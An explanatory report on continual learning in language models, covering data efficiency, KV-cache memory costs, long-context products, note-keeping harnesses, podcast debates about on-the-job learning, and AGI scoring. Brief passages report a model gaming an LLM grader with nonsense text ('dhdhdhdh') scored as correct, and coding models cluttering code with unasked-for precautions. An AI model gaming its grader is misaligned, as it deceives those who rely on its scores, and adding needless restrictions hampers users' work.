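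The simplest method is to train on the same text repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that four passes through a collection were almost as good as one pass through four times as much text. Further passes help less and less. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained several large models on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions. They also used a penalty on large weights about 30 times stronger than usual, which stopped the models from merely memorising the text. They estimated that, with unlimited computation, this approach would need 5.17 times less data than their standard method to perform as well. A single model an eighth of the group's size could be trained to imitate the group and keep 83% of the benefit of averaging.

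Other methods create new training material. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025), Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in a collection, trained a model to write one from the other, and used it to produce new documents for pretraining. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much original text. Each additional document tends to help less than the last, so this result doesn't mean the method cuts data needs twelvefold.

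Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict patterns on a grid, each produced by a different hidden rule, before training them on ordinary text. This warm-up made the models learn from the text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, so they would need about a third less text in a single pass. A warm-up of 160 million tokens of patterns worked better than one of 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

The largest reduction in data was in a game, Minecraft. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap described in 2025, learned a simulator of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised inside it. It learned to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of actions, without playing the real game during training. It also clearly outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. The other reductions were in text, and nobody has built a comparable simulator of everything that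 text describes.

### Learning one new skill

After pretraining, a large model can learn a task in context from far fewer examples than a model starting from scratch would need. OpenAI's original tests of GPT-3 typically used between ten and a hundred examples per task.

Fine-tuning usually takes more examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 carefully chosen examples to teach a 65-billion-parameter model to answer general requests. People judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The examples mostly taught the model how to present knowledge it already had, so their number is a poor guide to how many it would need to learn something new.

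Reinforcement learning can improve a model using a single problem, if the model can attempt it enough times. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small maths language model on one problem. Its score on a standard set of maths problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the result of training on 1,200 problems. All but 8.6 points of the gain came from putting answers in the expected form. The model also made thousands of attempts at the problem, all marked by a computer, whereas a manager who could easily give a model one report to practise on couldn't mark thousands of drafts.

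## 2020 to 2026: Long contexts and written notes as memory

In-context learning, which OpenAI demonstrated with GPT-3 in 2020, lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context window. Developers have since tried to make it last longer by enlarging the window and by saving text outside it for later use. Leading models can now find details in almost a million tokens of text with few errors. Leading products still carry mostly text from one session to the next, and critics doubt that a skill can be stored as text.

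### Learning from the prompt

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 a short description of a task, some solved examples and a new case to solve. The tasks included removing stray symbols from a word and using an invented word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the model scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as fit in its context window. Larger models generally gained more from the examples than smaller ones.

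A score can rise because the model has learned something new or because the examples have shown it which existing skill to use. Brown and colleagues left open which was happening. On TriviaQA, the examples more likely showed the model which skill to use, since a few sample questions can't teach it the answer to a different one. The invented word is a better example of new learning, because its meaning appeared only in the prompt.

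### Keys, values and the cost of storing them

Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. In each layer of the network, every token gets a key, a list of numbers that later tokens can match against, and a value, a list of numbers that holds what the token can contribute. Each new token also produces a query, which the layer compares with the keys. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, give the standard formula, which comes to this:

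y[i] = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ v[j], where aᵢⱼ = exp(q[i]·k[j]/√d) / Σₜ exp(q[i]·k[t]/√d)

Here q, k and v are the query, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and the sums run over the tokens up to i. The output y[i] is a weighted average of the values, with more weight on values whose keys better match the query. If the window holds two tokens and their scores, q·k/√d, are 3 and 0, the first gets about 95% of the weight and the second about 5%.

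In the company's case, the model computes keys and values for the manager's remark about refunds. When it gets to refunds in its next draft, its queries can match those keys, which lets the instruction affect what it writes. The software stores all the keys and values in the KV cache, which grows with every token. Once the software deletes both the cache and the text it was computed from, the model no longer has the instruction.

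The cache takes up a great deal of space. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values. Each key or value is 128 numbers long, and each number takes 2 bytes. The formula in MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* then gives, for each token:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB

The first 2 is there because keys and values take separate space. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compares the cache's size per token with the number of bits in the weights per training token. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.12 trillion bits, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 0.075 bits per token. The cache holds about 2.6 million bits per token, roughly 35 million times as much.

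Patel infers from the gap that storing so much information is what lets models learn from so little data in context, but also makes the approach scale very poorly. The arithmetic supports the second conclusion better than the first, because it measures storage rather than learning. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Most of the 2.6 million bits hold detail that the model computed from the text and could recompute.

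The ratio also depends on engineering choices. With the older form of attention, the same model would have 64 sets of keys and values per layer instead of 8, and the ratio would be about 280 million. According to Martin Alderson's history of the technique, developers made that eightfold cut with very little loss of quality, so models cannot have been learning eight times as much before it. The 0.075 bits is also only an average, since some passages leave almost no trace in the weights and one that appears thousands of times in the training data can leave a strong one. The calculation doesn't compare models with people.

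### Six months of work in tokens

Here is a rough estimate of the storage a job would need. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours. An employee who heard or read 150 words a minute, a normal speaking speed, for all of that time would take in about 9.4 million words, or 12.5 million tokens. An hour of video uses about a million tokens, by Patel's figure, so video of all 1,040 hours would use about a billion. The table gives the cache for each at Llama 3 70B's 320 KB per token and at the 70 KB that ByteByteGo's *Why An LLM’s Memory Gets Expensive and How to Fix It* gives for DeepSeek-V3.

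| Record of six months | Tokens | Cache at 320 KB | Cache at 70 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's 26 corrections | about 5,000 | 1.6 GB | 0.35 GB |
| Every word heard or read | 12.5 million | 4.1 TB | 0.9 TB |
| Continuous video | 1.04 billion | 340 TB | 73 TB |

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so storing one employee's verbal record for Llama 3 70B would take about 50 of them. In 2024 the AI company Magic, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, said that storing a 100-million-token cache for the larger Llama 3.1 405B would take 638 H100s per user. Magic had trained its own small model that handled that length with a fraction of one chip.

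The corrections fit easily in any current context window, while the full verbal record is about 12 times as long as a million-token window. Stored as plain text, that record takes up only about 50 megabytes, but a model would need terabytes of memory to attend to all of it at once. Developers have therefore worked both on making attention more efficient and on choosing which text to load.

### Longer windows and cheaper attention

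GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, or about five pages. GPT-4's held 8,000 on release and GPT-4 Turbo's held 128,000, according to a January 2024 list in *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023). By mid-2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 offered a million and Meta's Llama 4 offered 10 million (Hazy Research, *Cartridges*, 2025).

Long context windows are expensive to run because all users' caches have to share the chip's memory. Hazy Research calculated that one H100 running a small Llama model could generate a total of about 10,000 tokens a second when each user had 1,024 tokens in context, but only about 130 when each had 128,000.

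Developers have shrunk the cache in several ways. In some models, groups of queries share keys and values, so Llama 3 70B stores only 8 sets per layer. In others, some layers attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so their part of the cache stops growing. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed form of the keys and values and expands it when needed, which adds computation to every read. Engineers can also round each stored number from 16 bits to 8 or 4.

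Eyuboglu and colleagues trained the cache itself. The model generates questions and answers about a long document, and training then adjusts a small set of keys and values, with the model's weights frozen, until the model answers as it would with the whole document in its window. On long-context tests, these trained caches matched the results of using the full document with 38.6 times less memory. When the researchers instead trained the cache to predict the document's text, the model memorised the text perfectly but did badly on varied questions about it. Training on self-generated questions takes a lot of computation, so the method suits texts that many people ask about, such as a company's manuals, better than conversations that change every minute.

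### Summaries, searches and playbooks

When a session outgrows the model's context window, the simplest remedy is compaction, in which the model writes a summary of the session so far and continues from that. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out earlier, because the summary had left out the reason for the change. OpenAI acknowledged the same weakness in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, writing that each compaction can drop details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves.

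A harness can instead keep the full text and search it when needed. Packer and colleagues' MemGPT does this much as an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk. When the context window is about 70% full, the software warns the model to save anything important. When the window is full, the software removes about half the messages, adds them to a running summary and keeps the originals in a searchable database. The model decides when to search the database or edit its notes.

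When asked questions about earlier conversations, GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly from a summary and 92.5% with the memory system MemGPT. The gap mainly shows how much information a summary loses. Each history had five sessions of about a dozen messages, and Packer and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's context window could hold about 140 messages, so the whole history would probably have fit without a memory system. The questions had short factual answers, so the test measured only recall.

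More recent systems save advice about how to do a task. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model builds a "playbook" of such advice. One copy of the model attempts a task, a second works out what went right or wrong, and a third turns the lessons into short entries. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the model. Ordinary software adds the entries to the playbook, so the model never rewrites the whole document.

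That precaution came from watching an older system fail. On a test that uses simulated email and other apps, the older system had built up 18,282 tokens of notes and was getting 66.7% of tasks right. At the next step the model rewrote its notes in only 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes. The playbooks beat strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks. The model could build them without being given the right answers, using signs such as whether its code ran, but a weekly finance report gives few such signs.

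Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, work better from long, detailed notes than from concise ones. The best length seems to vary by task. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later system in which the model also revises its own method of keeping notes, and the resulting notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. Notes from a strong model lost some of their value when a weaker one used them, though less than with the earlier method. A company that switches to a cheaper model may therefore get less help from its old notes.

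### What the products of late 2026 remember

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and accepts up to 922,000 as input, according to the software directory TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released the same month, has a window of one million tokens (TrustList, *Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). Both windows are about the same size as Gemini 2.5's in 2025.

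Models have improved more at using the space. One common test, MRCR v2, puts eight very similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce its answer to one of them. OpenAI published these results:

| Length of conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

As the conversation grew, the older model's score fell by almost 18 points and the newer model's by less than 4. Earlier in the year, Aigazine reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens, compared with about 18.5% for previous versions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Patel that such declines can arise when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI may have overcome a persistent problem with long contexts.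 However, the test specifies what the model should look for. In September, the model would have to recognize without a reminder that what the manager said about refunds in March applied.

Price also limits how much of the window people use. A request to GPT-6.2 Astra with more than 272,000 input tokens costs double the usual input rate, so reading 922,000 tokens costs nearly $15, not counting output. Reusing a stored cache cuts that to about 74 cents, but users can store a cache for only 30 minutes or 12 hours, so someone who comes back after a weekend has to pay for the model to read everything again.

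The products depend on notes to carry information between sessions. Claude Code and ChatGPT keep the kinds of notes already described, and *Codex Becomes Persistent Dev Workflow Agent* describes a preview feature that saves preferences and corrections in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex also gained an experimental alternative to compaction, in which the model keeps notes across context windows and can search earlier windows for details missing from its notes.

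Some products also reorganise their notes. ChatGPT does this in a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. Patel uses the same word for a much more ambitious idea, in which a model would build simulated practice tasks from its day's work and train its weights on them. He knew of no product that updated its weights differently for different users. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers cannot train its weights themselves either.

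### Can notes teach a skill?

Patel's best-known objection to notes, from his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares language models to saxophone students. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Nobody would learn to play if the teacher instead sent each student away at the first mistake and wrote down what went wrong for the next student to read before trying to play Charlie Parker, even though the instructions would get better each time. Patel thinks language models are in the same position, because a model starts each session as a new student with only the notes from earlier ones.

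He had seen something like this when writing an essay with a model. Its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them. Its suggestions then became good, but when the session ended, the model lost its feel for his style. He doubted that a summary could preserve it.

The best reply is that a harness can save the full text of a session instead of a summary. While a model's weights are frozen, whatever it learns during a session depends entirely on the text in its context window. If the harness saves the model's bad paragraphs along with Patel's rewrites and loads them all the next week, the model can rebuild the same keys and values and continue from where it stopped.

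The model also starts out able to write, so the saved text only has to show how one person's taste differs from the usual. In office work, a note can even do part of the job, which written instructions for playing the saxophone cannot. For example, a saved script can put refunds on their own line every week. Zhang and colleagues' playbooks include code of this kind.

Some evidence suggests that better models benefit more from notes. When Anthropic had its models play the card game Slay the Spire, access to saved notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Anthropic did not give the underlying scores with that comparison, so the gain could be large or small. The result also may not extend to skills like musical performance, which are harder to describe in words than a turn-based card game.

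Patel replies that a store of past sessions cannot keep growing. He argues that people compress their experience into intuitions instead of remembering every working day, and that this compression helps them to generalise. Reloading old sessions can restore what a model learned from a few paragraphs, but not a skill that takes months of examples to acquire, unless someone finds a small selection of examples that works as well as the whole set. A million-token window has a lot of room for such a selection in text, but very little for video editing, one of Patel's examples, because a single hour of footage fills it.

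## 2025: Is continual learning what AGI still lacks?

Patel's doubts about written notes are part of his larger argument that language models cannot take over most jobs because they do not learn on the job. Between June and December 2025 he made this case in two essays and discussed it with three well-known AI researchers on his podcast. All three agreed that the models lacked something important, but they disagreed about what.

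### A hundred hours of podcast work

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, drew on more than 100 hours of trying to build language-model tools for his podcast. He asked models to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick out clips to post online and help write essays. These are short text tasks that should suit a language model, but he rated the models 5 out of 10. The bigger problem was that they didn't get better with practice. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite a transcript but couldn't learn his preferences over time, so he still paid a person to do it. His editors had improved by noticing small things, such as what his audience liked, without anyone designing a training programme for each part of their work.

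He inferred that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. He therefore thought that if AI progress stopped completely, fewer than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him to expect white-collar work to be automated within five years even in that case, because the work is so valuable and data on each task is easy enough to collect.

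Patel's tasks may be a poor sample of office work. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that most white-collar hours are spent on less personal work, and that Patel's job is probably harder than most to automate because he is an exceptional performer. He also thought that using the tools better would fix many of the failures. Patel could load saved rewrites into each session and add a comment to a program explaining why an optimisation should stay.

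These remedies still need a person to choose the examples and write the comments, whereas Patel's editors did the equivalent work themselves. Zvi accepted that continual learning remained unsolved. He mainly disagreed about how much depends on it, because he expected businesses to rearrange their work around whatever models can do. Patel and Zvi were partly measuring different things. A model that did half the tasks in every office would transform the economy, as Zvi predicts, but could still be unable to do any one employee's whole job.

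In a reply that Zvi quotes, Ryan Greenblatt questioned Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is unlike the way people learn. He suspected that people on the job also notice when something went well or badly and adjust. On this account, models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each adjustment. Both abilities can be measured, and both were improving. Greenblatt guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast tasks, though no company offered this as an easy-to-use feature.

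Patel's even odds for 2032 apply to an AI video editor that, after six months on the job, understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add this ability to current models, but OpenAI had released GPT-1 only seven years earlier, and another seven years seemed long enough for someone to find one. He therefore based the date on the general pace of progress, not on an estimate of the work remaining. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought someone might discover a trick that removed the limitation, as developers had done when they used reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step.

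### Learning from consequences

Richard Sutton doubted that language models were the right starting point. In September 2025 he told Patel, in the podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, that these models learn what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen. A reinforcement learning agent acts, observes the result and receives a reward, so it can check what it has learned against events. He said a language model has no goal, because predicting the next word changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, there is no right or wrong thing for it to say, so nothing in normal use can correct it.

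Many jobs provide a clear result only after months or years. Sutton's answer is a value function, which estimates how well things are going along the way. In temporal difference learning, a method he helped to invent, the agent learns from changes in that estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next one. r is any reward received between them, and γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a chess program captures a piece and its estimated chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7. With no reward yet and γ = 1, δ is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the program can reinforce the capture without waiting for the end of the game.

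Patel doubted that rewards carry enough information to teach a new employee everything about clients and the company. Sutton replied that an agent would also use everything it sensed, not just rewards, to learn a model of the world, meaning its beliefs about what each action leads to.

Patel disputed the claim about goals because models trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and so seemed to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, where a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, but said that it has to learn them in the physical world. He also said that language models do not change when something unexpected happens. That is true of a released model's weights, but Patel's rewritten paragraphs improved the suggestions that followed within a session. Cursor now changes the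 weights too, by retraining its coding model on users' reactions. Sutton's criticism therefore applies more to how companies usually train and release language models than to what such networks can learn.

His prediction that other systems will overtake them rests on history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, his influential 2019 essay, he argued that methods that rely on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that use more computation. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton said this was possible in principle but had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that researchers become attached to the human knowledge they started with.

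DeepMind's game-playing systems give him mixed support. AlphaZero learned without human games and was stronger than its predecessor, AlphaGo. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human StarCraft players, then improved a great deal through its own play. Both systems could practice without the limits that most office work imposes.

Sutton's argument most relevant to employment is what he calls the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is so large that no training can anticipate the particular people a worker will meet and what they like, so the worker has to learn these things along the way. This offers a general explanation for Patel's experience with his editors. It is a strong reason to expect that useful workers must keep learning, but it doesn't show that the learning has to change the weights, since a written note can hold something like one manager's rule about refunds.

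Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. But in his team's tests, continual backpropagation fixed loss of plasticity, not forgetting.

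### A decade to build a digital intern

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Patel in the podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy* that agents would take about a decade to get right. By an agent he meant something a company would hire instead of an employee or intern. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy*, noted that his own definition of an agent was different, and that he had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" only the day before. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought that label was premature at best.

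Karpathy said that, besides being unable to learn continually, agents lacked intelligence, could not handle enough kinds of input, such as images and sound, and were bad at using computers. His most recent evidence came from writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. He had written his own routine to synchronize eight graphics processors, but coding models kept trying to replace it with the standard component. They also cluttered the program with unnecessary precautions. He found them more useful for routine code and for Rust, a language he knew less well.

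Karpathy concluded that models were poor at writing code unlike any existing code. This was one reason he doubted that AI would soon speed up AI research, which depends on such code. His example doesn't show a failure of long-term memory, because the unusual routine was in the program the models were working on. He attributed the problem to too much memory of how programmers normally do things. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so his experience is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

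Karpathy suggested that a person builds up something like a context window during the day, and that the brain distils part of it into its weights during sleep. To learn continually in a similar way, a model would have to review what had happened, write practice material for itself and train on it, perhaps changing only a small set of weights reserved for one user.

Karpathy said this is difficult because a model's outputs are much less varied than they look. He said that ChatGPT produces only about three jokes, and that a model asked to reflect on the same book chapter ten times will write almost the same thing each time. Training on too much of this text makes the model worse. However, Yang and colleagues found with synthetic documents that training on model-written text can work within limits. Karpathy thought developers could probably get more varied outputs from models, but that it would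 be tricky to keep those outputs from drifting into nonsense.

A model learning at work would also need some way to tell good work from bad. Karpathy described a training run in which one language model graded another's maths solutions. The scores suddenly became perfect because the solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the grading model had never encountered and happened to rate as certainly correct. Developers can train the grader to reject that string, but he expected the new version to give other nonsense high scores. Greenblatt's worry about unreliable self-judgement concerns the same problem.

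Karpathy did not think better memory would be enough. Language models already memorise far better than people, he said, and can recite a random sequence after training on it once or twice. People can't do this, which forces them to look for patterns. He would like to remove much of a model's knowledge, keep the part that solves problems, which he calls the cognitive core, and let the model look up facts.

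He said that these problems were solvable but difficult, and that a decade felt right after about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. He did not reach that estimate by adding up the time each problem would take.

### Memory as one-tenth of intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues published their attempt to define AGI in the same month. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each ability includes several narrower ones. There is no fixed set of questions. The paper describes kinds of task, with examples, and anyone can try them on a model by hand. Its scores were:

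| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

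Storing memories was the only ability on which GPT-5 scored zero, but it accounts for just 10 of the 43 points the model lacked. With a perfect score there, GPT-5 would have reached 67 out of 100. It would still have had large gaps in vision, working memory and speed, and would still have made things up when recalling facts. On this measure, continual learning is one of several things AGI still lacks.

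The storage tasks mostly test memory, not improvement with practice. For example, an AI may have to name someone it met the day before, or summarise the ending of a novel draft it read then. One of the reasoning tasks is closer to learning from a manager's corrections, though it takes place within one session. The AI has to use feedback on its attempts to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards. The task is worth one point, which GPT-5 did not earn.

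The score of zero for storage also depends on whether saved notes count as part of the system. ChatGPT was already saving notes about its users in 2025, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard searching stored text as a workaround. If the notes count, the ChatGPT of late 2026 would probably earn at least a few of the ten points, given OpenAI's figures for factual recall.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to weighting the abilities equally. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing memories still earns nine points for its speed, and he doubted that a system unable to retain new information between sessions should count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues would agree, since their definition of AGI requires a score of 100. The objection is stronger for scores below 100, because a system with no lasting memory could reach 90 and appear close to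 AGI.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead applies the geometric mean to the same results, so that strengths don't make up for gaps. This kind of average multiplies the scores together and then takes a root. GPT-5 scored 100%, 0%, 25% and 50% on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8%, but the geometric mean is 1.9%, apparently calculated with a tiny positive number in place of the zero. A zero for storing memories has a similar effect on a model's overall score. Neither kind of average is based on what jobs require, so choosing between them can't settle how long poor memory will delay automation.

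### Why people generalise better

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, sees the basic problem as generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. In November 2025 he told Patel, in the podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was struck that they did so well on hard tests yet had so little economic effect. A coding model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

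Sutskever suspected that companies designed their reinforcement learning tasks with public tests in mind, and that test scores therefore rose faster than general ability. He compared models to a more extreme version of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique. He and Patel both expected a second student, who practises for 100 hours and also does well, to have the better career.

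Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, and suggested that pretraining might be equivalent to a childhood, or to evolution. Sutskever saw some similarity to both but thought the amounts of data were too different. He said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model trains on and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

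Evolution could explain some of this advantage. People's ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours has inherited abilities that help a lot. Sutskever argued that evolution cannot explain why people learn mathematics and programming so well, because those skills are too recent. He concluded that people have a better general method of learning.

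The platform-game experiments by Dubey and colleagues partly support this argument, because people kept a large advantage over a learning program even when the graphics were unfamiliar. But the players could still use what they knew about how games work. Someone learning mathematics can likewise draw on older abilities, such as language and a sense of space, so even a recent skill can owe a lot to evolution.

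Patel separated two problems that Sutskever's diagnosis brings together. The first is sample efficiency, since models need far more data than people. The second is that models are harder to teach. A junior researcher learns from a mentor by talking and looking at the mentor's code, without automatically scored exercises. Patel linked this second problem to continual learning. Sutskever's answer to it was close to Sutton's. He said that a learner driver has a reliable sense of how well the drive is going, without an outside score. But he thought that value functions, which give a model a similar estimate, would only make training faster, and that developers could get the same results without them. He believed there was some deeper principle of learning and said that he had opinions about it, but that competition between companies kept him from discussing them.

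He forecast a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or roughly 2030 to 2045, but gave no calculation. He also said that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to reproduce.

Sutskever also sees the goal differently from Hendrycks and colleagues. He pointed out that humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines a superintelligence that starts work like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor. If that is the goal, continual learning is essential by definition, however much a model knows at release.

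### Why pay for skills one at a time?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) took as evidence the supply chain that had grown up to sell AI companies reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the effort to earlier expert systems, for which companies paid specialists to write down their reasoning as code. Millidge had moved slightly towards longer timelines as a result.

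Patel's best example comes from a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and that every job contains many such small tasks, which change from day to day. Training a separate model for each one wouldn't be worthwhile. He thinks human workers are valuable precisely because they don't need separate training for each task.

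Patel's two possibilities leave out timing. Suppose an environment costs $1 million and adds $200,000 a month to a company's sales. It pays for itself in five months, so a company that expected a human-like learner in three years would still buy it. A company that was unsure might buy it as insurance. The spending therefore suggests that AI companies don't expect such a learner within months, but it is weak evidence about what they expect in the few years after that.

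Training in advance can also make sense after a better learner arrives, because a developer can teach a skill once and copy it to every user. Sutton called such copying "a huge savings". Patel accepts the point for common tools such as browsers, but replies that most jobs depend more on skills specific to one company. That reply is the strongest part of his case, and it doesn't depend on what the companies were buying.

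Zvi had already questioned the comparison with human workers in his reply to the June essay, because people need expensive training too. An American doctor goes through college, four years of medical school and about four years of residency, and many other employees cost more than they bring in for years. If a company invested as much in one specialised model, with its own tools and a rule for passing unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, the result might be far better than anything Patel got from adjusting prompts. Companies rarely do this while general models are improving so quickly. Such training would also suit a job with thousands of similar positions better than the biologist's work with slides, where it might serve only one laboratory.

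Some people who expect AGI within five years gave Patel another explanation for the spending. They think companies are building an automated AI researcher, and that millions of copies of it will then work out how to learn from experience. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century. He added that an AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so companies that train models to make them must expect to need the skill for other work. But a company can pursue automated research while training models for office work that it can sell now. And a researcher can discover how to build an ability without having it, just as engineers designed aircraft without being able to fly. Patel's objection depends on whether AI research requires months of accumulated experience, or whether a system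 can do it with long sessions and good notes.

Patel also argued that models weren't used more outside coding because they lacked necessary abilities, and not only because businesses are slow to adopt new technology. Borrowing a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he noted that skilled immigrants find a place in the economy quickly. He thought an equally capable AI should be even easier to hire, since it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. Patel may be right that the models lack necessary abilities, but this doesn't show that continual learning is the missing one, since unreliable work would also limit their use.

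Patel himself mentioned another reason models might look more useful than they are. A small number of outstanding people produce much of the value in knowledge work, so a model that matches the median worker on tests may add much less value than its scores suggest.

In June he predicted a sudden jump in the value of AI once someone solved continual learning, though he also expected flawed early versions. By December he expected it to arrive gradually, like in-context learning, which developers are still improving years after GPT-3. He allowed another 5 to 10 years for continual learning to reach human level. If those years start with a first release in 2026, they end between 2031 and 2036, a range that includes his earlier date of 2032.

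Patel does not expect continual learning to be the last obstacle. He predicted that by 2030 companies would have made significant progress on it and be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but that AI would still fall short of AGI, which he defined as the full automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He admitted that if someone in 2020 had shown him Gemini 3, Google's model from late 2025, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He concluded that jobs require more than he had realised. His mistake is also a reason for caution about his current view, because it shows how hard it is to tell in advance which abilities a job needs.

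## 2025 to 2026: Failure to learn from feedback as a barrier in companies

In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel blamed slow adoption on the models' limits, not on stodgy managers. A month later, *The GenAI Divide*, by MIT researchers Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), seemed to confirm this. It reported that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI, and that the main barrier was that most systems do not retain feedback, adapt to context or improve over time.

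Their evidence is too weak to support either claim as stated. Later accounts suggest that models' failure to learn from feedback is a real problem for companies, but that companies can often reduce it by having people write down the information the model needs.

### What the 95% figure counts

The researchers belong to Project NANDA, which develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They then estimated how far organizations had got with general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and with tools that a company builds or buys for one task, such as analysing contracts.

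| Stage reached | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

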